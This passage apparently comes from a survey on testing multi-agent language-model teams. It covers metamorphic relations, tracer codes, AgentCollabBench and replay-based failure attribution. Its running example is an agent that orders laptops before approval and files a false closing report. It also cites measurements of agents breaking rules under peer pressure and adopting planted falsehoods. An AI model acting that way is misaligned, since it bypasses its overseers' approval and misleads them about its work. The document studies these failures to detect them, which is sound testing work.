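The method also misses errors that are the same in both runs. A sine program that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x). Adding the relation sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 would catch that program, but a program that returns −sin(x) satisfies both relations. The verdict after passing a metamorphic test is therefore "unknown", as it is after passing one of Howden's necessity oracles. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes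 the same weakness in tests for false statements by language models, where a model passes if it repeats the same false statement under every rewording.

### Why a single log is not enough

A rule such as "no order before approval" divides logs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a team obeys the rule if all its logs are acceptable. In 2010, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider described requirements that can't be checked one log at a time, which they called hyperproperties. One example is that the average response time must be below a second. A single slow response doesn't break this requirement if the others are fast enough. An ordinary property is a set of logs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of logs, so it applies to all the logs a system can produce, taken together.

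Metamorphic relations are hyperproperties too. If T is the set of all logs that a team can produce, an ordinary rule φ and a metamorphic relation look like this:

- Rule: ∀a ∈ T: φ(a)
- Relation: ∀a, b ∈ T: R_i(in(a), in(b)) ⇒ R_o(out(a), out(b))

Suppose a team buys Model A when the quote for Model A comes first, but buys Model C when it reads the quotes in reverse. Together, the two logs violate the relation that the order of the quotes should not change the purchase. A monitor cannot find this violation in either log alone, however carefully it reads, because a team that always bought the same model could have produced that log.

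The formula is too strict for agents if read literally. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so two runs can differ even if the tester has changed nothing. The tester has to separate this random variation from a real violation. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with a transformation that leaves the problem exactly as it was.

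A company's archive will rarely contain two purchases that differ only in the order of the quotes, so the tester has to produce the follow-up run. Chen and colleagues warn that follow-up tests on a system in live use must not modify its database. In the laptop purchase, a follow-up run on the live system would order another 40 laptops. The tester therefore needs a simulated supplier and has to start both runs from the same state. If the source run had used up the stock of Model A, or if Searcher remembered the earlier purchase, a different choice in the follow-up would not be a fault.

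### Relations for a team of agents

The tester also has to decide which results to compare. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) changes the description of a task and requires the agent to reach an equivalent final state, whatever actions it takes and however it words its reply. This avoids many false alarms, since there are often several good ways to do a task. But like a task-success metric, it can't distinguish an order placed before approval from one placed after. To find hidden failures, the output relation has to cover events in the log, such as which requirements reached Buyer and whether the approval came before the order.

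Here are five relations for the laptop team. Each depends on an assumption about what the change doesn't affect, and the last column gives a case where that assumption is false.

| Change | What should stay the same | When the relation is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | The requirements that reach Buyer | "At most 50,000 euros" has become "around 50,000 euros" |
| Reorder independent quotes | The chosen model | A later quote corrects an earlier one |
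| Rename the agents | All events, under the new names | The name "Reviewer" was the only sign of who may approve |
| Add an irrelevant message | The order and its approval | The message matters after all, for example because it announces that the office is moving |
| Tighten the budget | The chosen model, if it is still affordable | The company wants the best laptops that the budget allows |

Rewording a task can accidentally change what it requires. "A reviewer has to approve the purchase before the order goes out" might become "The purchase needs a reviewer's approval". The new sentence sounds equivalent but omits when the approval must come, so Buyer's early order would break a rule in the source run but not in the follow-up. Gupta's transformations include replacing a date with "tomorrow", which preserves the meaning only if the agent knows today's date.

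A tester who changes a name has to change it in every prompt, in the program that routes messages, and in any list of who may approve purchases. If one of these still contains the old name, a purchase may fail for a reason unrelated to the agents' judgment.

The budget relation predicts when the order should change as well as when it should stay the same. Suppose the company wants the cheapest laptops that meet its requirements, and the suppliers' prices stay the same. If the team spends 48,000 euros when its budget is 50,000, it should place the same order when its budget is 49,000. With a budget of 45,000, it should order nothing, because the cheapest suitable laptops cost more than that.

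If the team orders 40 laptops for 44,000 euros instead, the ordinary grader passes both runs, since each is within its budget. But one run must be wrong, because either the team overlooked cheaper laptops in the source run, or it dropped a requirement such as encryption to stay within the tighter budget. Someone has to look at the laptops to find out which.

### Reordering the quotes for the laptops

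Suppose Searcher receives three quotes in this order: Model A for 1,200 euros, Model B for 1,240 and Model C for 1,180. It proposes Model A. In the follow-up run, the tester reverses the order of the quotes, and Searcher proposes Model C. The purchases cost 48,000 and 47,200 euros, so both runs pass the grader. Searcher seems to take whichever quote it reads first.

This isn't necessarily a failure. The company asked for encryption and a maximum price, not the cheapest laptop. If Models A and C both have encryption, both purchases are acceptable, and a relation that requires the same model in both runs raises a false alarm. The tester could weaken the output relation to require only a suitable model in each run. But a monitor with access to the product data can check that on each log separately, so the comparison would add nothing.

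The relation becomes valid if the company adds a rule for choosing, such as "buy the cheapest suitable model", and no two suitable models have the same price. Then at most one of the two choices can be right. The source run's choice of Model A was wrong if Model C has encryption, and the follow-up's choice was wrong if it doesn't.

Reordering the quotes would probably not reveal the three hidden failures in the original log, because the relation still holds when both runs fail in the same way. If Searcher leaves encryption out of every message to Buyer, it is missing from both logs. If Buyer never waits for approval, it places both orders too early, and both closing reports are false.

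A tester can expose a consistent error by changing something that should affect the result. For example, Reviewer could approve the purchase in the source run and refuse it in the follow-up, which should then contain no order. Because Buyer orders without waiting for Reviewer's decision, the order appears in both logs and the relation fails. Cho et al. collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers, and "the results should differ" was the second most common requirement, after "the results should be the same".

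#### When the order carries meaning

An agent usually reads messages from several other agents as one continuous text, so the messages have to be put in some order. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a message's position influences which parts the agent attends to and how it reasons. Its design puts messages from agents further back in the workflow first and messages from direct neighbours last. Shuffling these messages could well change the result.

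Whether such a change is a fault depends on why the messages were in that order. If the quotes arrived in a random order, their position shouldn't matter. But a correction has to come after the message it corrects, and an agent in a negotiation can't accept an offer before someone makes it. The 1998 paper has a similar restriction, since reversing the start and the destination is a valid test for the route program only if there are no one-way streets.

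The order in which agents act raises the same issue. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) suggests that changing the order should not affect the final answer "under well-defined constraints". Three Searchers that each ask a different supplier for a price could act in any order, but Buyer and Reviewer could not, because the company's rule specifies which of them acts first.

### AgentAssay's four families

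Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, groups relations for agents into four families:

- Permutation relations concern order. If a tester shuffles the documents that an agent has retrieved, the facts in its answer should stay the same. Shuffling the list of available tools shouldn't change the result of a task with a clear solution.
- Perturbation relations concern other changes to the input. A little noise shouldn't change the verdict, and a harder task shouldn't receive a higher average score than an easier one.
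- Composition relations concern agents that work in sequence. If the first agent hands over a correct intermediate result, the next should produce a correct final result with at least a given probability. Replacing an agent with an equivalent one shouldn't change the verdict on the whole sequence.
- Oracle relations use known properties of the task. The output must have the required format and respect limits such as a maximum of 100 words. For some tasks, repeating the work should change nothing, as when an agent formats a program that it has already formatted.

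Several of these don't avoid the oracle problem. Testing whether a correct intermediate result leads to a correct final one requires knowing what "correct" means at both points. A word limit can easily be checked on a single run, so it is an ordinary rule and needs no second run. The noise relation assumes that a small change in the text is a small change in meaning, which can be false, as when the word "not" is deleted.

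Replacing an agent is the most interesting relation for a team because it tests what happens when messages pass between different models. A tester could run Searcher on another language model and compare what reaches Buyer. But the relation assumes that the two versions of Searcher are equivalent. If encryption reaches Buyer with one model and not with the other, the two versions really do differ, but the team may have been working properly before the replacement.

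### What the experiments on single models found

Most of the experimental evidence comes from language models working alone. In the largest of these studies, Cho and his co-authors implemented 36 of their 191 relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024. The models answered questions about a text, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated how positive a text was, or identified the relation between two people or things. The transformations included spelling mistakes, synonyms, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences.

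On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of the tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, and for individual relations it ranged from 0% to 80%. Since the questions came from datasets with known answers, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer in the source run was right:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
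| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The figures are rounded, so they add up to 101%.)

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relation still held in nearly three quarters of those. A model that misinterprets a question will often misinterpret its paraphrase in the same way. In another 11% of the tests, the source answer was right but the model violated the relation. Many of these faults appeared only in the follow-up, so comparing the source answer with the known answer would have missed them.

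#### False alarms

Cho and colleagues read more than 900 violations and judged that 62% pointed to real faults and 38% were mistakes of the test. The 38% is a share of violations, so it isn't the false alarm rate. About 18% of tests produced a violation, so if 38% of all violations were spurious, about 7% of all tests would have raised an alarm without a fault (0.18 × 0.38). This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of violations from every combination of model, task and relation.

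The most common cause of errors was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. A program that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a reader might not understand either. Other errors came from the similarity score used to decide whether two answers had the same meaning. In question answering, the test often treated two replies that both meant "unknown" as different. It also reported a violation when one run described Charles II as the son of Charles I and the other called him the successor, although both are true.

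The right comparison depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review shouldn't change a verdict of "positive", but it may reasonably raise a numerical score. The tasks with free-form answers caused the most trouble. When the model had to choose one of three fixed labels, comparing the outputs caused no false alarms.

Another reason to give agents' messages fixed fields, as in the negotiation experiments, is that a program can then compare two of Searcher's proposals exactly.

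Even a relation with many false alarms can be useful for comparing versions of a system. Bhardwaj proposes measuring how often an agent violates a relation before and after a change. If the test is equally unreliable both times, a clear rise in the rate still suggests that the change made the agent worse, though the rate can't show whether the first version was any good. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations chosen for the system and tracking their failure rates over time.

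#### Scientific problems and reasoning

De Zarzà and co-authors applied eight transformations to 19 problems from subjects such as physics, chemistry and economics. They ran each of seven models once on each version. A solution counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical. The share of stable results ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

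A serious weakness of this measure is that two correct solutions may use different words, which lowers the similarity, while a solution with one wrong digit may be almost identical to the reference. The 27.0% therefore doesn't mean that gpt-oss-20b changed its answer in 73% of cases.

De Zarzà and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones of the same family. Their own figures support this only in part:

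| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% stable | 69.7% stable |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% stable | 67.1% stable |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% stable | 64.5% stable |

In two of the three families, the larger model was stable more often. For Hermes 4, comparing the average size of the changes gives the opposite result, so the conclusion also depends on the measure used.

The results do support reordering the facts as a test. Reordering lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.171 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.270, while the two Qwen3 models changed little. Adding a comparison with a different scenario or a common misconception lowered every model's average score, but it could mislead a reader too. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this addition doesn't strictly preserve the meaning, and they treat it as a stress test.

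#### Agents that use tools

ReliabilityBench tests agents that schedule meetings, book travel, handle support requests and sell products. Gupta used 20 tasks and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Light changes to a task included synonyms, a different date format and reordered constraints. Stronger changes added paraphrases, irrelevant information and corrections partway through the request. In half of the runs, Gupta also made some tool calls fail.

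Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the stronger changes. With 160 runs at each level, that is 14 more failures. GPT-4o's success rate was 88.8% with the stronger changes, so the two models were about equally sensitive. Because several changes occurred together, the figures don't show which caused the failures. A correction partway through a request is a harder test than a synonym.

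Gupta used metamorphic relations to produce new test cases and judged them with an ordinary oracle, a program that checked each final state against a known goal. The results are more reliable than a comparison of two answers whose correctness is unknown, but they don't show how well such a comparison would have worked on its own.

The models in these three studies are one or more generations old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

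### Planners and coders

There is much less evidence about teams. De Zarzà and colleagues leave them to future work, noting that a small change may spread from one agent to the next. Terragni lists new relations for agent systems among the open problems. The main exception is *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested three teams that write software: MetaGPT, PairCoder and Self-Collaboration. In each team, one agent turns the request into a plan and another writes the program. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

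GPT-4o reworded the requests by rephrasing a sentence, adding one at the end, splitting one into two, or merging two into one. A manual check of 500 rewordings found that 99.2% had kept their meaning. Lyu and colleagues then searched for rewordings that caused trouble. They started from tasks that the team had solved and gave each new version a reward:

reward = (p − p′) + (1 − s)

Here p and p′ are the shares of ten attempts that passed the tests with the old and the new wording, and s is the average similarity between the old and new plans. Reworded versions with a positive reward became the starting points for further changes. The search on a task ended successfully when all ten attempts at a reworded version failed.

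The table shows four of the 36 combinations of team, model and set of tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes.

| Team and model | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairCoder, GPT-4o | MBPP, short exercises | 73.8% | 67.9% | 7.9% |
| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | HumanEval, short exercises | 81.7% | 67.1% | 17.9% |
| PairCoder, GPT-4o | CoderEval, real projects | 47.6% | 15.9% | 66.7% |
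| MetaGPT, DeepSeek | CodeContest, competition problems | 15.2% | 2.4% | 83.3% |

The relative drops ranged from 7.9% to 83.3% across all combinations. The 83.3% drop was only 13 percentage points, because MetaGPT solved few of the competition problems to begin with. PairCoder lost about 32 points on CoderEval. It normally uses example tests to improve its programs, and CoderEval doesn't provide any.

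These figures are for the worst wordings the search found, so a user's ordinary rephrasing should cause a smaller fall. Chance may also have contributed. A team that solves a task in one attempt out of ten on average has a 35% probability of failing all of its next ten attempts (0.9¹⁰), even if the wording stays the same. The search tried many wordings, so it had many chances to find such a series.

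#### What got lost between the agents

Two developers examined a sample of 150 failures. In 113 of them (75%), the plan was correct but the coder implemented it wrongly. The plan was wrong in 23, and the remaining 14 came from ambiguous requests.

In one task, the program had to remove from a list every number that occurred more than once, so that [1, 2, 2, 3] would become [1, 3]. The planner wrote "remove all duplicates" without explaining the term. The coder kept one copy of each number and produced [1, 2, 3]. Searcher's message to Buyer has the same defect, because what it says is correct but it omits something the next agent needs.

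Lyu and colleagues could identify the faulty run because they had tests for every task. Without such tests, one could still run the programs from the original and the reworded request on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Zheng and colleagues describe such a method, called metamorphic prompt testing. It would detect that [1, 3] and [1, 2, 3] differ, but not which list is right. If the coder misunderstood "duplicates" in the same way both times, the programs would agree and the comparison would miss the error.

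Lyu and colleagues also tried to repair the failures by giving the team several wordings of each request and adding an agent that explained the plan to the coder and checked the program against it. This solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures, depending on the combination. The result supports their diagnosis that information was lost between planner and coder, although the extra wordings also helped.

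A task-success metric could detect all the failures in this study, since the programs failed their tests. None of the experiments described here measured how often metamorphic relations detect hidden failures in a team, such as an order placed before it was approved.

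## How can a test show whether agents used what they told each other?

Suppose Searcher had passed on the encryption requirement and Buyer had ordered laptops with disk encryption. Buyer might have followed the message, or it might have taken the first model on offer, which happened to have encryption. The log could look the same in both cases.

A tester can learn more by interfering with the run than by only observing it. They can plant a recognisable detail in one agent's input to see how far it travels through the team. They can also change a message and rerun the team from that point to see whether the message made a difference.

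### A code in place of the encryption requirement

A tracer is a unique marker that a tester plants in one agent's input to follow it through the team. For the laptop purchase, the tester could change "with disk encryption" in the request to "must meet SEC-7Q41", an invented standard. No agent can know this code from training, so if it appears in Buyer's order, it must have come through the messages. Searcher dropped the code if it is missing from event 2, and Buyer dropped it if it is in event 2 but not in the order.

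Buyer could copy the code into a comment field and still order an unsuitable laptop, so finding the code in the order doesn't prove that Buyer used it. To test whether it did, the tester can write the simulated supplier's catalogue so that only one model meets SEC-7Q41 and that model is neither the cheapest nor the first listed. An order for that model would be strong evidence that Buyer acted on the code.

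*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) also separates information that agents lose in communication from information they receive but fail to use. In its experiments on synthetic tasks, language models sometimes had difficulty using complete messages. Longer messages from Searcher would not help a team with that problem.

### AgentCollabBench

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures to test teams of two to six agents on 900 tasks planted with tracers, rules and falsehoods. The tasks cover software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. People wrote 39 of them. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the rest, and two reviewers independently checked those drafts.

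The instruction decay rate measures whether an agent keeps a rule under peer pressure. The agent's instructions contain a firm rule, and other agents invite it in messages to break the rule, mildly at first, then more strongly. Agreeing to a single exception counts as a violation.

instruction decay = turns that break the rule / turns in which the rule applies

Tracer durability measures how far a marker such as "DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5" travels. Agents that receive no messages form layer 0, and every other agent is one layer below its deepest sender.

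tracer durability = deepest layer whose output contains the tracer / deepest layer in the team

If Planner, Searcher and Buyer form a chain, they are in layers 0, 1 and 2. A tracer code that Searcher passes on but Buyer drops scores 1/2. In the original laptop log, Searcher dropped the requirement, so a tracer code in place of the requirement would score 0.

The consensus pollution rate measures the spread of a false statement that the tester gives to one agent.

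consensus pollution = responses that treat the falsehood as true / responses exposed to it

An agent can count as having adopted a falsehood without repeating it. In one task, the false statement was that two programs communicated on port 8080. An agent adopted it by asking whether the traffic went in both directions and planning its firewall rules around that port.

Finally, a team does task A and then task B in the same session, and task A contains private markers.

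leakage = private markers from A that appear in B's output / all private markers from A

A program searches the text to measure tracer durability and leakage, while a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decides whether an agent broke a rule or adopted a falsehood. In the results below, a higher score is better only for tracer durability.

| Model | Instruction decay | Tracer durability | Consensus pollution | Leakage |
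|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 3.4% | 80.3% | 17.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 84.5% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9% | 94.0% | 20.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.1% | 62.6% | 40.3% | 4.9% |

Qwen was clearly better than the other three models at preserving tracers, and Llama was clearly worse than the others at resisting falsehoods. The differences in leakage are small enough to be due to chance, as are the differences in consensus pollution among the three models other than Llama.

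Mazumder and colleagues also varied the pressure on Llama. Consensus pollution rose from 40% to 81% as the falsehood became more plausible, and tracer durability fell from 73% to 36% as the agents became more isolated. Both measures therefore respond to the risks they target. Leakage also changed in the expected direction, but the trend was weaker and could be due to chance.

#### Tracers and topology

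The benchmark includes five topologies. In a branching tree, messages spread from one agent to several others. In a converging topology, one agent has to merge messages from several others. In a fully connected team, every agent writes to every other agent. The custom topologies contain loops. The table shows tracer durability for each topology.

| Topology | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
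|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 76% | 84% | 97% | 48% |
| Branching tree | 77% | 76% | 91% | 49% |
| Converging | 49% | 64% | 82% | 21% |
| Custom | 96% | 96% | 99% | 90% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Topology explained 7% of the variance in tracer durability for Qwen, 15% for Gemini, 23% for GPT 4.1 mini and 40% for Llama. Part of this effect comes from the fully connected teams, where no agent has to relay anything. Those teams' scores of 100% also mean little, because the rule for numbering layers starts with agents that receive no messages, and a fully connected team has no such agents.

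Among the three topologies that require relaying, the converging one had the lowest score for every model. Mazumder and colleagues illustrate the problem with a team preparing a program for deployment. A Configuration Manager passes on a verified container image, a packaged copy of a program that someone has checked. A Security Auditor, working from other information, names a different image. The Deployment Engineer merges the two inputs into a complete, valid configuration file that passes every check on the result but doesn't contain the verified image.

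A recorded run of GPT 4.1 mini failed in a similar way. One of the merging agent's two inputs included a requirement, labeled a critical security constraint, that all container images come from an approved private registry. The agent wrote a full deployment file but omitted the restriction.

Across the four models, 90 runs with a converging topology lost the tracer. In 47 of them, at least one input to the merging agent contained the tracer, but its output didn't. In 22, the tracer never reached the merging agent, nearly always because the agent that received it never wrote it in a message. In the other 21, a later agent dropped it.

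Mazumder and colleagues attribute the 47 losses to competition between inputs, in which an agent merging several messages has to weigh them and discards a constraint that only one of them contains. An agent in a chain has only one input, so this competition doesn't arise. The loss rates per message fit this explanation. When a message contained the tracer, the recipient dropped the tracer in 3% (Qwen) to 40% (Llama) of cases in a chain and 16% to 65% in a converging topology.

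But the experiment doesn't isolate competition as the cause. Each task came with its own topology, so the converging tasks also differ from the chain tasks in content. The average number of inputs barely correlated with tracer durability (−0.07), although durability should fall as more inputs compete. A more direct test would keep the task the same and put the constraint in one, two or all three of the merging agent's inputs.

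Merging may also remove false information. With all four models, the planted falsehood spread least in converging teams. For GPT 4.1 mini, 7% of responses in these teams adopted it, compared with 18% to 23% in the others. However, the effect of topology on falsehoods was clearly more than chance only for Llama. Connecting all the agents directly would preserve the encryption requirement, but it could also help a wrong price spread.

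#### What an exact search misses

An exact search for a tracer code reports a loss whenever the code is missing, even if the plan states the requirement in other words. In one run of GPT 4.1 mini, the code "DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS" stood for a requirement to keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The merged plan mentioned neither, so the team had lost the requirement as well as the code. The score would have been the same if the plan had included "keep raw data for 97 days" without the code.

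Mazumder and colleagues looked for words from the code in the output of all 47 merging agents that had lost a tracer. They found none and conclude that paraphrase doesn't explain the losses. But a search for separate words would almost certainly have found "data" in a plan for processing data, so their check seems to have treated each code as a single word. If so, it could find almost nothing that the exact search had missed. They acknowledge that the measure can miss a paraphrase.

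A meaningless code such as SEC-7Q41 avoids this problem because it is hard to paraphrase. But agents may copy a strange code more faithfully than a plain requirement, or drop it more readily, so its survival rate only estimates how often the encryption requirement would survive. AgentCollabBench also doesn't relate its measures to task success, so these rates don't show how often hidden failures occur.

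### Teams that answer correctly without collaborating

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested teams of agents on types of question they were not designed for. Software had used 60 examples to choose each team's roles and connections for one type of question. The agents in the main experiments ran on GPT-oss-20B. A team built for legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, compared with 38.9% for the team built for science.

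The logs of such transferred teams often showed little teamwork. In one, an agent assigned to extract legal text did physics calculations. In another, a validator solved the problem again instead of checking the answer it was given. When a model judge sorted 100 logs by MAST's categories, 59.1% of the errors concerned roles or the flow of information. So and colleagues call high accuracy with poor collaboration "illusory coordination" and propose two measures to detect it.

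Both measures use a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is close to 1 if they have nearly the same content and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Role alignment for an agent is

R = S₁ × (1 − S₂),

where S₁ is the similarity between its role description and its output, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and those of the other agents. If Buyer's output has a similarity of 0.6 to its role and 0.3 to the other outputs, R = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If all the agents write nearly the same thing and S₂ rises to 0.9, R falls to 0.06.

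Connection significance adds up the messages that an agent receives, each with a weight α and a sign s:

O = Σ αₓsₓ, with αₓ = exp(sim(x, y)) / Σ exp(sim(z, y)).

Here y is the agent's output, x is a message, and z runs over all the messages, the role description and the task. A model judge sets s to +1 if the message could be useful to the recipient and to −1 otherwise. Suppose Buyer receives one message, and Buyer's output has a similarity of 0.8 to the message, 0.5 to the role description and 0.6 to the task. Then α = 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.65 + 1.82) = 0.39, and O is 0.39 if the judge decides the message could be useful and −0.39 if not.

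On six sets of questions, So and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and either role alignment (−0.10 to 0.11) or connection significance (−0.08 to 0.12). They conclude that a correct answer doesn't show whether the team worked as intended.

#### Do these measures capture collaboration?

We would also expect a near-zero correlation if the measures captured collaboration badly, and there are reasons to think they do. Text similarity is a crude proxy for influence, because a validator that ignores a message and reaches the same answer on its own will still write something similar to it. The weights also can't get close to zero. In the example above, Searcher's message would have a weight of 0.22 even if Buyer's output had a similarity of 0 to it.

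The sign of O therefore depends mainly on the judge, which sees the task, the recipient's role and the message, but not what the recipient did with the message. The judge's instructions are also lenient, because it only has to decide whether the recipient could "extract any value" from the message. Searcher's message, "Model A, 1,200 euros each", would pass easily, and Buyer's order would resemble it, so O would be positive even though the encryption requirement was missing.

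Role alignment has similar problems. One agent in the legal team has to reduce the chosen answer to an option number in brackets. If it does that, its output looks nothing like its role description, so S₁ is low. When a validator correctly confirms an answer, its output resembles that of the agent it checked, which raises S₂ and lowers R.

So and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on these measures. They kept a team's roles and replaced its connections with those of teams built for other questions, or kept the connections and replaced the roles. The last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

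| Questions | Original team | Other connections | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5% | −0.6 | −15.2 |
| Detective stories | 47.9% | +2.8 | −13.4 |
| Facts from several documents | 58.4% | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| Science | 38.9% | −0.2 | −8.6 |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | −2.5 | −12.2 |
| Common sense | 72.5% | −1.5 | −18.6 |

Changing the connections made the most difference for questions that require facts from several documents, where agents have the most to gain from each other's messages. The small differences on other questions suggest that it hardly matters there who writes to whom. But the agents still exchanged messages along the new connections, so showing that the messages were useless would require a run in which agents received none.

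Much of the 15-point drop after the legal team's roles were replaced could come from one set of roles with the wrong answer format, rather than from poor collaboration. The team built for common-sense questions had instructions to answer "true" or "false", and it got only 0.6% of the multiple-choice legal questions right. The other four transferred teams got between 53.4% and 63.2%. The average for all five is 48.2%, almost the same as the 48.3% after the legal team's roles were replaced. Without the true-or-false team, the average would be 60.2%.

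### Editing a message and replaying the run

A tester can check the influence of a single message by replaying the run. In the laptop case, the tester restores the state just before event 2, adds "with disk encryption" to Searcher's message and lets the team continue. If Buyer now chooses a suitable model, the omission mattered. If Buyer places the same order, and Model A lacks encryption, passing the requirement on would not have been enough.

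*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to agents that search for documents. It deletes one document from the search results, replays the run from there and compares what the agent does next with what it did in the original run. How useful a document seemed on its own did not predict the effect of deleting it. This result is a reason to doubt scores like connection significance, which rate a message without testing what happens if the message changes.

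Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe four ways to change what an agent has seen. Applied to event 2, each would answer a different question:

- Repairing the message by adding the encryption requirement tests whether the omission mattered.
- Keeping the words but attributing them to Reviewer tests whether the sender mattered.
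- Replacing the message with irrelevant text of the same length tests whether the content mattered.
- Inserting an error, such as a wrong price, tests whether Buyer would notice it.

#### DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated this kind of test to find out why teams fail. Most of their experiments used Magentic-One, in which a central agent, the Orchestrator, makes plans and gives instructions to others, such as a WebSurfer that browses the web. GPT-4o ran the agents. DoVer works in four steps:

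1. A language model divides the log of a failed run into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a model suggests which step went wrong and why.
3. A model rewrites the Orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent at that step.
4. The software restores the state before the step, inserts the new text and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

Dividing the log is useful because a run can go wrong more than once. In one run, the team tried four times to find information on a web page. It tried scrolling the first time and a calendar the second, and each approach went wrong at a different point.

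Ma and colleagues tested 234 edits on web research tasks and other general assistant tasks. They used a model to compare the logs from before and after each edit and assess whether the agents had carried out the edit and how much progress they had made.

| Verdict on the suggested cause | Result of the three reruns | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeed | 49 |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the edit and make clear progress | 16 |
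| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the edit without clear progress | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 |

In a refuted case about a train's arrival time, the model attributed the failure to WebSurfer not finding a data file, and the edit told WebSurfer to open the file. WebSurfer had already opened it in the original run, so following the instruction didn't help. In an inconclusive case, the edit told WebSurfer to go straight to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues later added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer's edits could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

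Between 17.6% and 27.5% of the reruns succeeded, depending on the set of tasks. On mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49.0% succeeded. Editing at the suspected step worked better than giving feedback at the end of a run. In one set, end-of-run feedback rescued none of the 26 failed runs.

A successful edit shows that the new instruction helped, but the old one may not have been at fault. For example, an edit containing a better search strategy could compensate for a mistake made elsewhere. A "refuted" verdict doesn't rule out the suggested cause either, because the team may have corrected that mistake and then failed because of another.

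#### Separating the edit from chance

Ma and colleagues compare the edited reruns with the original failure, not with reruns of the unedited message. Some failures disappear on a second attempt even without an edit. The mathematics team solved 2,186 of 2,400 problems in its first run, so at least some of its 214 failures were probably due to chance.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this control in a benchmark for single agents. They replace one action and let the agent continue five times, then replay the original action five times from the same point:

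effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original

The same formula works for a message. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of how agents' wording affects a hidden-role game, similarly uses unedited replays to measure random variation.

An unedited replay still can't show which aspect of the message mattered. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) tested agents that answered multiple-choice questions with help from another agent's message. It measured how many more questions an agent could get right if someone picked the best of its answers with hindsight. The apparent benefit was about as large when the agent received a message meant for another question, or when the options were reordered, as it was with the real messages. A test of whether Buyer used the encryption requirement should therefore also include a replay with an irrelevant addition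 of similar length.

#### When a replay finds no effect

If deleting a message changes nothing, the agent may have ignored it, or another message may have contained the same information. For example, if Planner and Searcher both tell Buyer about encryption, deleting either message alone may have no effect, even though Buyer relies on at least one of them. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) distinguishes these cases by deleting messages one at a time, in groups and at random. If deleting a group changes the decision but deleting any one message or a random selection doesn't, the messages in the group were redundant.

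The wording of an edit can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited sentences in language models' written reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Handwritten replacements barely changed what the models did, but replacements the model generated itself in the same context sometimes changed it a lot. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences, which didn't fit the surrounding text. This may not apply to messages between agents, but a tester could reduce the risk by having Searcher write several versions of event 2 and choosing one that mentions encryption.

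#### Restoring the same state

A replay also has to restore everything the agents had open or stored. Ma and colleagues couldn't use published logs of failed runs, because these contained only messages. They had to add replay support to both agent frameworks, which took considerable work. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that few methods intervene in runs, and names irreversible actions, outside services and cost as obstacles.

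Even an exact copy of the saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Although the copies were identical and used the same random seed, 9 of 24 continuations diverged from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 of 24 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the current position in the random number sequence, and saving that position too removed every difference.

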